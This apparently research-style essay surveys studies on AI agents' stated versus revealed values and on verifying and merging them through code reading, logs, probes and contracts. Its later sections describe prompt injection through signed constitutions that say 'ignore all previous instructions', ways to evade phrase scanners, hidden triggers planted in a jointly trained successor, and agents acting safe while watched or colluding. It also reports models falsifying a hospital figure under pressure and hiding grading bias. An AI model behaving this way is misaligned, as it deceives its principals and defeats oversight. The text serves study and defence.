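Gu and colleagues compared how often a model endorsed a principle in general questions with how often it followed that principle in scenarios. A model that endorsed a principle in 9 of 11 questions (82%) and followed it in 5 of 10 scenarios (50%) would have a deviation of 0.32. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 completely reversed its position.

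A second measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, gives extra weight to choices that seemed very unlikely from the model's general answers. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 on it and Gemini 0.424, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that context changes GPT's underlying principles more deeply. But both measures are calculated from the same answers, so neither can show what happens inside a model. The divergence also depends on a constant of 0.001 that prevents division by zero. A principle that a model never endorses but always follows scores 3 with that constant, and would score 4 with 0.0001.

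The three answers about the car are less contradictory than they look, because a model would give all three if it counted one death it causes as equal to between 2.5 and 5 deaths it fails to prevent. The bonus question asks about someone's motives, not what they deserve. So a short statement of principle was a poor guide to what these models chose, but they could still have had consistent trade-offs that the statement left out.

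### Letting a model answer "it depends"

Other researchers compare whole rankings of values. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write thousands of dilemmas that set those values against each other. In one, an AI that monitors research discovers that another AI has exaggerated a drug's results. Reporting this would support truthfulness, while keeping quiet would protect terminally ill children who would die without the drug. Each choice a model makes counts as a win for the values that support it. The wins and losses from 3,000 dilemmas give each value an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

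Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which value in each pair mattered more. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 when asked, but first in the choices they made in the dilemmas. The correlation between the stated ranking and the one inferred from choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With only 16 values, neither figure differs reliably from zero, so the stated rankings did not help predict the choices, but they were not the opposite of them either. Claude's choices were also more consistent across settings than its statements were across wordings (0.762 against 0.550, where 1 is perfect agreement).

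This kind of ranking doesn't show how much was at stake in each dilemma. If the dilemmas happen to pair serious invasions of privacy with modest benefits, privacy will rank first even for a model that would give up a little privacy for a large benefit.

Forced choices can also hide a lack of preference, because the model still has to pick an option. Gu and colleagues instructed models to pick a side, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on 84% of their general questions, and they left the model out of their results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) treated neutral answers as information. They repeated Chiu and colleagues' comparison on 24 models, but also let the models answer that the values are equal or that it depends.

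When the models could give neutral answers about values in the abstract, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these answers and built each stated ranking from the rest. The rankings then matched the models' forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Much of the original gap therefore came from making models rank values when they had little or no preference between them. More capable models also tended to show a closer match (a correlation of 0.58 across the 16 models with a capability score).

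When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some versions of Mistral-3-8B were neutral in nearly every dilemma. With neutral answers excluded, a ranking may rest on very few choices, so a correlation near zero doesn't mean that these models act against the values they state. It does suggest that many of them have no firm order of priorities, or that they learned in training to avoid committing to one. An agent at work can't always stay neutral, because unless it can refer a decision to a human, it has to choose, for example, whether to send a file.

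Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and told it to follow the higher-ranked value in every conflict. A few small models, such as Ministral-3B, became somewhat more consistent with their rankings, but many others, including all the Claude models, became less consistent. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which Andy Liu and others found that similar instructions improved alignment by about 23% with a set of three values but only about 4% with six.

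The instruction is stricter than the priorities the models had stated, since a model can rank privacy above creativity without treating the slightest privacy concern as more important than any amount of creativity. Even so, the result is a problem for protocols like VCP, which give a model the joint value set as text. An agent may be able to follow three agreed priorities, but a list of sixteen could leave its behaviour unchanged or make it worse.

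### Models that have to carry out their choice

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model's answer to a hypothetical scenario, like the one about the car, isn't really a revealed preference. They had 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6, choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they picked. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They also tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. An agent could sincerely say it values honesty and still avoid work that requires telling people what they don't want to hear.

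The more capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. That trend weakened when the researchers excluded models that strongly tended to choose whichever option came first, or whichever came second.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing and doing "widens sharply" once models work as autonomous agents. Results from controlled tests are more mixed. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) described a situation to a model in the third person and asked what was right, then put the model in that situation and asked it to act. In one case, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. OLMo-3-7B consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure,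 but when put in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure. Llama-3.1-8B also showed a gap between judgement and action, but the test detected none in three other models. One of those three, Tulu 3, shares a base model with Llama-3.1-8B but was trained differently afterwards, so the gap isn't inevitable in language models. All five models were small, and they "acted" by choosing a letter from a menu.

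Reblitz-Richardson also describes an earlier experiment by Strakhov and Claude, in which models acted by using software tools. The nine models reversed 47.6% of their choices when they went from discussing a dilemma to acting in it. But each model answered only once in each mode, with some randomness in its answers, so chance could explain some of the reversals.

When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices matched their judgements more closely. However, reasoning also made OLMo-3 more likely to obey a written rule when doing so would harm someone who wasn't present. Agents that reason before they act may therefore follow a joint value set more faithfully, including any bad rules in it.

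### Are the values real but badly described?

A model might have stable values but report them poorly. The best evidence for this comes from *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave models medical cases, asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and separately asked how likely the illness was. From the two answers, they could work out how the model weighed its possible mistakes. For example, a model that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should prefer diagnosing the illness to ruling it out whenever it puts the probability above 20%.

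They then asked each model what weights it was using. The table shows how many of each model's decisions fitted the weights it stated, and how many fitted the weights they inferred.

| Model | Stated weights | Inferred weights | Inferred weights when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
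| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |

The inferred weights have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit. Still, a model that could describe its own priorities should have done better than 24%.

Undeclared values can also systematically bias an agent's work. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled as coming from different models. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, while OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. The agents mostly didn't tell the user that the labels had influenced them. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The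 biases were often small, but a handshake based on these agents' declarations would not account for them.

Real-life dilemmas show a similar pattern. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. The values models reported in the questionnaire correlated only weakly with the values behind their choices (0.32), though the correlation for 47 human participants was only slightly higher (0.41). Yet the ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair. This looks like a stable set of values that the questionnaire fails to capture, but the models may simply have recognised which option was sensible advice. Either way, two agents from rival companies could end up negotiating over a difference in their stated values that doesn't exist in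 their choices.

### Is there a stable ranking to describe?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that models' choices between outcomes fit a more coherent utility function as the models become more capable. Anyone who thinks models instead have no settled priorities, and produce a new set for each situation, has to explain this result.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the coherent choices and then tested whether the same preferences affected the quality of the models' writing. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94.4% of further choices. Then they gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2%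 of the time, which is about chance. A plain instruction to make a strong effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without working harder for those it ranks highest. In Alexander's thought experiment, the paperclip AI's utility function guides everything it does, but a ranking that a model gives only when asked would be a poor basis for a merger.

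Yamin and colleagues' results also support this view to some extent. Adding a probability to the prompt helped the models apply their existing weights, but it also changed the inferred weights, as if deferring had become less desirable. The last two columns of the table therefore describe different priorities. When the researchers told the models which weights to use, their decisions usually moved in the right direction, though some moved too little and others too far. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

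The closest test to what a handshake requires is in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). Three recent open models played games with a scripted partner whose strategy they knew. One game was a two-player version of the shared-pool game from Niranjani and colleagues' experiment, in which contributing benefits the group at the contributor's expense. A low contribution could mean that a model doesn't care about its partner or that it fails to plan ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated how much weight each model gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment, alongside its planning, habits and random slips.

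Preferences estimated from 15 choice tests, ten established and five newly designed, didn't consistently predict how the models played the three games. But estimates from one game did help to predict choices in the other two. Together, these results are hard to explain if models have no stable priorities, or if a single ranking governs everything they do. The most likely explanation is that models have trade-offs that hold across similar situations but change with the kind of task. General statements of a model's values describe it badly partly because no single ranking would be correct for every kind of task.

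### A joint value set that neither agent follows

Suppose a hospital's agent and a home-care company's agent have to agree on what to send each other about patients they share. They can send the full record, a list of medications or nothing. The hospital's agent sincerely declares that it weights care and privacy 80-20, and the company's agent declares 70-30. With equal merger weights, their joint value set weights care and privacy 75-25. In sample cases, however, the agents' choices imply weights of 40-60 and 30-70, which average 35-65. (All the figures are invented.)

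| What to send | Care | Privacy | Joint score from declarations | Joint score from choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Medication list | 6 | 7 | 6.25 | 6.65 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The agents agree to send full records. When the first patient goes home, the hospital's agent sends only the medication list and the company's agent sends nothing, because these choices score highest on the weights each agent acts on. Each appears to have broken its promise, although neither lied.

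If the weights behind their choices are stable, the two agents have missed a deal that suits both. The medication list is the hospital agent's favourite option and scores 6.7 for the company's agent, whose own favourite scores 7. Their developers could have found this deal by testing each agent on sample cases and writing its declaration from the results. But the hospital may want care to come first, as its declaration says. In that case the agent's choices are wrong, and rewriting the declaration to match them would carry the error into the agreement.

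Stable values would also weaken the agreement over time. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with strongly held values such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those values. They tended to break such instructions more often as the work went on. Two agents that strongly favour privacy might therefore send full records during a trial, then gradually stop sending them.

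If the agents have no stable weights, testing them first wouldn't solve the problem. The hospital's agent might send the full record when a request mentions a nurse at the bedside, and nothing when it mentions data protection. Its 40-60 weighting would then be an average over the requests the developers happened to test, and a different set of requests would produce a different figure. Harsanyi's formula would have no fixed utility functions to add. The agents could still agree on an action, such as sending the medication list whenever a patient goes home, and leave ordinary software to carry it out. That would work for discharges, but it wouldn't settle what to do when a patient's relative asks for the same list.

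## Can an agent verify another's values and hold it to the merged set?

Suppose the home-care company's agent sends the hospital's agent a document stating that it never passes patient data to advertisers. Before relying on the document, the hospital needs to know whether the company issued it, whether the company's agent follows this rule now, and whether it will still do so once it has the records.

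A digital signature, like those on VCP's constitutions, shows only whether the document is authentic. The company can sign a false statement, and the signature remains valid if the company later replaces the model behind its agent.

### Reading the other agent's code

One way to check whether a declaration is true is to read the program that makes the agent's decisions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who submit programs that can read each other before acting. The main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the scores from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Agent A's score comes first.

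| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by defecting, and the same is true for B. Two ordinary players therefore both defect and score 0. Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player scores 2. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A scores 0 at most. The same is true for B, so neither has a reason to switch, and the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

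Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the minimum the others could force on it. For the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI, these outcomes include the Nash deal, the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and many others. Reading each other's code can therefore help the AIs enforce a bargain, but they still have to choose which one.

Requiring an exact copy makes the arrangement fragile, because one extra space in either program leads to mutual defection. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) instead proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches a step that cooperates outright, and every earlier step copies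 it. A program that always defects averages only 0.15 points against one of them.

A program can also base its choice on a mathematical proof. One called DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement. A short enough proof that both DupocBots cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds.

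CupodBot does the reverse and cooperates unless it finds proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and scores 3, while CupodBot cooperates and scores −1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways, and since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, DupocBot must be the one that defects. An agent that trusts its partner until it finds proof that the partner will defect can therefore lose to one that requires proof of cooperation first, even if both publish their code.

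Proofs may also be too long to find. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. The program would cooperate with DupocBot, but only because it would search for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and fail to find one. Nobody knows whether DupocBot could prove that this search fails within its limit on proof length. If it couldn't, DupocBot would defect against a partner that was going to cooperate.

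### Is that the code that runs?

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs to a shared computer, which runs the same files it compares. When two AIs run on separate computers, neither has a guarantee that the other will act on the program it showed. One could show a cooperative program and run a different one, or run the program it showed and override the result.

Special hardware could narrow this gap. A chip can compute and sign a fingerprint of the software loaded on a machine, which a partner can compare with the code it inspected. Both sides then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the fingerprint covers only one machine. A company could run the approved agent there and have a different agent elsewhere act on what the approved one learned.

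Agents can sometimes cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs under this condition and found that greater transparency increased both how much cooperation could last and how much evolving populations settled on. They regard this as a possible danger because some safety methods rely on AI systems to challenge or report each other, and systems that can read each other's code may find it easier to collude instead.

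### Language models as code readers

General programs have been poor at analysing each other. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly. Language models are better at reading code, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' code.

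*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could predict a program's behavior from its code, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing program names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

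These programs weren't written to fool a reader, and the question was so narrow that a program that cooperated ten times and then defected forever would count as cooperative. In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, then revised them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some were told to deceive, and only those agents regularly wrote feints, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. The agents told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents.

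After the first round, the programs also read each other's code less, and the agents relied more on what had happened in earlier games. That makes sense for agents that meet repeatedly. But two AIs considering a permanent merger have no earlier mergers with each other to learn from, and one might need to deceive the other only once.

### What a log can prove

An agent that keeps its code private can still show a record of its decisions. In Mnemom's Agent Alignment Protocol, each log entry, called an AP-Trace, lists the options the agent considered, the one it chose, its reasons, the values it applied, and whether it needed to ask a human. Software then compares the entry with the agent's Alignment Card to check that the agent acted within its authority, consulted a human when required, did nothing forbidden, and cited only values it had declared. The software also scores the general similarity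 between the entry and the card from 0 to 1, warns if the score is below 0.5, and can flag drift over a series of entries.

This can catch an agent that openly exceeds its limits, such as a shopping assistant that takes out a subscription. It is much weaker against an agent that misreports its reasons. A shopping agent that secretly favoured high-commission products could give them the best scores, then log that it had picked the highest-scoring option for its principal's benefit, and every recorded step would match the card.

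Mnemom calls its system a transparency protocol, not a trust protocol. It warns in its documentation that "Verified does NOT equal safe", because a verified entry is only consistent with the declared values, which may themselves be bad. The log also records only a sample of decision points, so it may miss important reasoning.

A log is stronger evidence when someone else has an independent record of the same event. If the home-care company's log shows that it received a medication list, and the hospital's log shows that it sent a full record, at least one log is wrong. But the hospital has no record of what the company did with the data afterwards, which is what it most needs to know.

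### Inferring values from behaviour

A partner could infer an agent's values from its choices rather than its explanations. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Given a list of relevant values, the method learns how well each action or situation serves each value (the value's "grounding") and how much weight a particular agent gives each value. It learns these from comparisons between pairs of behaviours and from demonstrations of agents making a series of decisions.

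Suppose, for example, that a delivery agent chooses between two routes. One scores 8 for speed and 3 for safety, and the other scores 5 for speed and 7 for safety. If its weight for speed is w and its weight for safety is 1 − w, choosing the safer route implies

5w + 7(1 − w) ≥ 8w + 3(1 − w)

so w is at most 4/7, or about 57%. Any weight from zero to 57% fits. More choices between different routes would narrow the range, provided that speed and safety conflict in different proportions.

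Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In a firefighting scenario, the harder task is learning what the values mean in practice. In a route-choice scenario inspired by Shanghai's road network, the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to recover. If the fastest routes also used the least fuel, an agent that cared only about speed would drive the same way as one that cared only about fuel.

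Verifying an agent's values is hard because many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour. Researchers use further criteria to choose among them, such as how likely each set makes the observed choices, but these criteria may favour the wrong goals. In a handshake, such an error could matter most in situations that nobody had observed.

The method also assumes that the agent's behaviour is guided mainly by its values. An agent that knew a potential partner was watching could take safe routes until the deal was done, and the method would recover the weights it had chosen to display. The method also does not add missing values to its list. If a delivery agent secretly preferred roads that passed a sponsor's shops, but the list contained only speed and safety, the method would have to attribute its detours to one of those. Tests of stated and revealed preferences suggest that weights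 that are accurate for one kind of task may not carry over to another.

### Looking inside a neural network

Behavioural tests show only what an agent does in the cases tested, so a partner might want to look inside the agent. A neural network's weights are part of its program, so two agents could compare weight files to confirm that they run the same model. This is Tennenholtz's exact-copy test, and it works even if nobody understands the weights. It doesn't help agents with different models, and it isn't enough when two copies of the same model have different instructions.

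Researchers study an unfamiliar network's activations, the numbers it computes while handling an input, to learn about its goals. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that tends to appear when a model is considering a commission. If altering that pattern changes the model's recommendations, that is good evidence that commissions influence the agent, regardless of what it has declared.

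Evidence of this kind can support a specific suspicion, but as of late 2026 it can't certify that a large network has exactly the values in its declaration. A probe detects only the patterns someone trained it to detect, and a goal that matters only in rare situations may not show up during the inspection. Glass lists interpretability, the study of models' internals, alongside simulation and behavioural tests as ways to investigate "a system that may be optimizing for how it appears".

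Full inspection also requires access that companies rarely grant. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the model and privately test thousands of messages on it to find the one most likely to win a concession.

### Building the successor together

Even a perfect inspection establishes an agent's values only at that moment. Dai's jointly built successor avoids this problem if both agents hand over everything they own. Both must be able to watch the whole construction, understand what they are building, and check that the other has kept nothing back.

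The handover is risky because whoever goes first depends on the other to follow. The agents could reduce the risk by transferring resources in small steps. Suppose each has 100 units and transfers 5 at a time to the successor. After seven rounds, the successor has 70 units and each agent has 65. If strength depends only on resources, the successor is now stronger than either agent and can make both finish the transfer. An agent that backs out earlier gains little, because its partner is never more than one step ahead.

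This works only if the successor has the agreed values. If it is a trained neural network, the agents may not be able to confirm that by watching its construction. Even if both agents approve the training data and the objective, and the successor follows the joint value set in every test, it may have learned a different goal that leads to the same actions in those tests. One agent could also plant a hidden trigger in the data that later switches the successor to that agent's goals. If the agents discovered either problem only in the seventh round, it would be too late for either one to stop the successor alone.

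### Conditional commitments

Two agents that want to remain separate could each make a commitment that takes effect only if the other makes a matching one. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends this idea to private information by letting an agent make its disclosures conditional too.

Conditional disclosure could help an AI with a secret weapon, which may lose its advantage by proving that it has one. The AI would reveal the weapon only to a program already committed to giving the AI a larger share and to not using the information to prepare a defence.

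DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents with such devices can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator. They also explore cases where full cooperation is possible with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure. These results are consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which concerns parties whose private valuations nobody can check.

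Commitment devices work only if each agent can see the other's commitment, confirm that it is binding, and check that what the other discloses is true. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Values are also harder to demonstrate than weapons, because an AI can fire a weapon at a test target but has no comparable way to show that it would never break a promise.

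### Outside enforcement

Agents that can't bind themselves could ask a third party to bind them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose A and B sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now scores 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 points for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector scores −1 + 2 = 1, which is more than the 0 points for defecting as well. So each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

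If the enforcer catches only some breaches, the contract may fail. With a 40% chance of being caught, defecting against a cooperator scores 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 on average, which is again more than cooperating scores. The chance of being caught has to exceed 50% for the contract to deter defection.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which each player has an incentive to exploit the others. In the table, 0% represents the scores the players would get if all defected, and 100% the scores if all cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the rest.

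| Arrangement | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation with changing partners | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated games with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Trusted mediator that plays for those who delegate | 70% | 100% |
| Enforceable contract | 80% | 100% |

The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. So agents told to pursue only their own scores can often design an arrangement that makes cooperation worthwhile. But the experiment guaranteed enforcement, and every relevant action was visible. A court or platform could enforce a deal between a shopping agent and a shop. Two superintelligences more powerful than everyone else would have no stronger party to enforce theirs, and a weaker enforcer might be bribed or overruled.

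The parties to a contract also have to anticipate what might happen. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested language-model agents that moved around a board, bargained and traded scarce resources. Contracts that could be turned into formal programs consistently beat the alternatives. But the paper warns that such precise contracts may do worse in volatile environments, where the parties can't foresee every outcome.

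### Committing to a principle

The hospital and the home-care company have a rule that covers only discharges, so it doesn't settle what to do when a patient's relative asks for the medication list. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes that agents based on language models make value-based commitments to each other, instead of revealing utility functions or source code. The two agents might commit to giving health information only to people who need it to care for the patient. They would then give the list to a daughter who gives her father his pills, but not to a curious cousin. Such commitments could cover many situations that a contract leaves out, and knowing each other's values could help the agents find further deals.

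Glass's experiment offers some evidence that models can interpret commitments written in ordinary language. It used nine short strategies for deciding whether to share money with another player based on that player's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 made 81 decisions, one for each strategy paired with itself and with each of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 97.5% of them and Claude Fable 5 with 96.3%.

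But understanding a partner's principles doesn't always lead to cooperation. Two of the strategies shared with cooperators and refused to share with pure takers. One also refused anyone who was generous to takers, while the other refused anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player. The two therefore refused to share with each other, even though each had read the other's strategy correctly.

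Nobody in Glass's game could make a false commitment, because the model judging the game carried out each document as written. Real agents carry out their own decisions, so they can break a commitment. *Full-Stack Alignment* leaves open how to prevent manipulation by agents "who falsely claim principled commitments", and how to assess a negotiator's integrity. A value-based commitment is easier to apply to new situations than a contract, but until these questions are answered, it is no easier to verify than any other declaration.

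A deposit could discourage some false claims. Suppose the home-care company would gain 30 by selling patient data, and the hospital would have a 40% chance of finding out. If the company would forfeit a deposit of 100 when caught, it would lose an average of 40 by selling the data, more than the 30 it would gain. A company that planned to sell would therefore do better to refuse the terms, but one that was sincerely wrong about its agent would still accept them. Deposits are also of little use in a full merger, where a successful cheat could gain everything its partner owns.

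## Can the exchange itself manipulate an agent's values?

A hostile declaration can harm the hospital as soon as its agent reads it, whereas a false one does harm only if the hospital relies on it. An agent built on a language model receives its principal's instructions and its partner's declaration as text, and nothing in the model reliably separates the two. Even an honest declaration resembles an instruction, because it describes how an agent should behave. If the home-care company's declaration told the reader to ignore its earlier rules and send full records, the hospital's agent might obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

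A signature does not prevent a constitution from being used to manipulate an agent's values. Creed Space's draft *VCP v1.1 Amendments* (2026) gives the example of an authentic, signed constitution that contains an instruction for the model to ignore all previous instructions.

### What the 2026 amendments check

The draft's main remedy is the auditor's second signature. Before signing, the auditor must scan the text for commands that override earlier instructions, passages formatted to look like user or system messages, and hidden control characters.

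Constitutions must also expire. The draft recommends 24 hours for safety-critical rules and a week for standard ones, with a maximum of 90 days for any constitution. Without an expiry date, someone could keep a signed declaration that the company had since withdrawn and present it years later as current. Each signed bundle also has a unique number, and the software rejects any bundle whose number it has already received.

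If a check fails, the software must not continue without a constitution. It can retry, use a copy of the same bundle that it verified within the past hour, or refuse the request. It must also reject a constitution that is too long for the model, because cutting the text without warning might remove the safety rules.

An attacker who can't alter a declaration may still be able to block the handshake by making the server that lists withdrawn declarations unreachable. According to Creed Space's *Module 6*, a guide to the current software, an agent that can't reach any of the listed sources rejects the declaration. Rejection is usually safer than accepting a bad rule, but it could delay a medication list that a patient needs.

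### What the checks miss

The draft's sample scanner looks for a handful of English phrases, so a hostile author could evade it by rewording them or writing in another language. The scanner would also flag an honest rule that quoted one of those phrases to warn against it. A careful human auditor could do better, but Value Context Protocol notes that a valid attestation doesn't prove that the review behind it was good or complete.

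A harder problem is that a constitution is supposed to contain instructions. The rule "Share full records with every care partner" has no hidden command in it. It might be reasonable if the hospital's managers wrote it and hostile if it came from a company that wanted the records. Checking for listed phrases can't distinguish the two cases because the wording is the same.

The current software accepts a constitution if an auditor has attested that it is free of injected commands, even if no auditor has reviewed it for harmful content. The software also runs its own content scan, but a declaration with objectionable values and no hidden commands could still pass.

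Withdrawal has gaps too. The issuer decides whether a declaration lists a place to check for withdrawal, and if it lists none, the software treats the declaration as still valid. Creed Space's *Security model* also leaves it to each application to specify which versions it accepts, so an attacker could present an older, weaker version that hasn't expired and that the recipient hasn't seen. Creed Space's *Use and legal notices* (2026) adds that the software was released without independent review.

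*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that adopted a shared "constitution" that an outsider could still edit. The agent followed hostile instructions that the outsider later added, and it passed the document to other agents. VCP's check for altered content would have caught that edit, but not the same instructions sent in an ordinary negotiation message, because no auditor reviews those messages.

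### Agents that follow the company they keep

A partner may be able to shift an agent's values just by expressing different ones, without hidden commands. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured the size of this shift for 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard psychological questionnaire, using ten yes-or-no questions for each value, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities. An agent read five other agents' answers and then gave its own updated answer. The researchers told some of the five to strongly endorse or reject the value, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 10.

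Their first measure, β-susceptibility, is the number of points the agent's score moves when the average of the other five moves by one. If β is 0.6 and the others' average falls from 8 to 3, the agent's score falls by 3. Across all 56 values, β averaged 0.605 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.408 for GPT-4o and 0.325 for Llama 3.3 70B, all now old models. The table gives averages for some groups of values in Qwen3-8B.

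| Group | Examples | Average β |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Excitement, variety, daring | 0.70 |
| Tradition | Devoutness, humility, detachment | 0.68 |
| Achievement | Success, ambition, influence | 0.63 |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness, honesty, loyalty | 0.47 |
| Universalism | Equality, social justice, peace | 0.42 |

Concern for one's public image had a β of about 1, so the agent moved point for point with the others. Reassuringly, honesty and fairness belong to the steadier groups, but the ranking of individual values held up only moderately on newly written questions (a correlation of 0.60).

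The instructions probably increased these shifts, because they told the agent to examine the other answers and then update its own. Telling it to put its own stance first generally made it less susceptible, but the effect was much larger for some values than for others.

When the other agents were confident but expressed no particular value, the target's score varied by 1.94 points, compared with 6.12 when they pushed a value. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute about 68% of the movement to the values the others pushed and the rest to their tone. In another test, five agents answering from different backgrounds moved the target more than five similar ones did, although the two groups' average scores were about the same. A company could try to exploit this by having several apparently independent agents make its case.

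### How far one agent's change spreads

The second measure, system susceptibility, is the average change in the final agents' scores divided by the size of the push given to an agent elsewhere in the network. If a push of 8 points moves the final agents' scores by 0.8 points on average, system susceptibility is 0.1.

Within each network, a push spread further when it started from a central agent or one whose messages could reach more of the final agents. It spread less when that agent also received messages from many others. The mesh network, with its many cross-links, had the highest average and the tree the lowest, but Liu and colleagues advise against comparing the networks' totals directly because they ranged from 4 to 11 agents. The effect also depended on which value was pushed. When they pushed every agent in the first of several layers, a value with a β of 0.98 stayed displaced through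 the later layers, while one with a β of 0.28 soon returned to normal.

These averages can hide a badly affected agent. Among the final agents, the one that moved farthest typically moved 2.4 times the average distance. A simple formula based on β and the agent's position in the network explained only 12% of the variation, so a developer can't yet predict which agents are most vulnerable from a diagram of the network.

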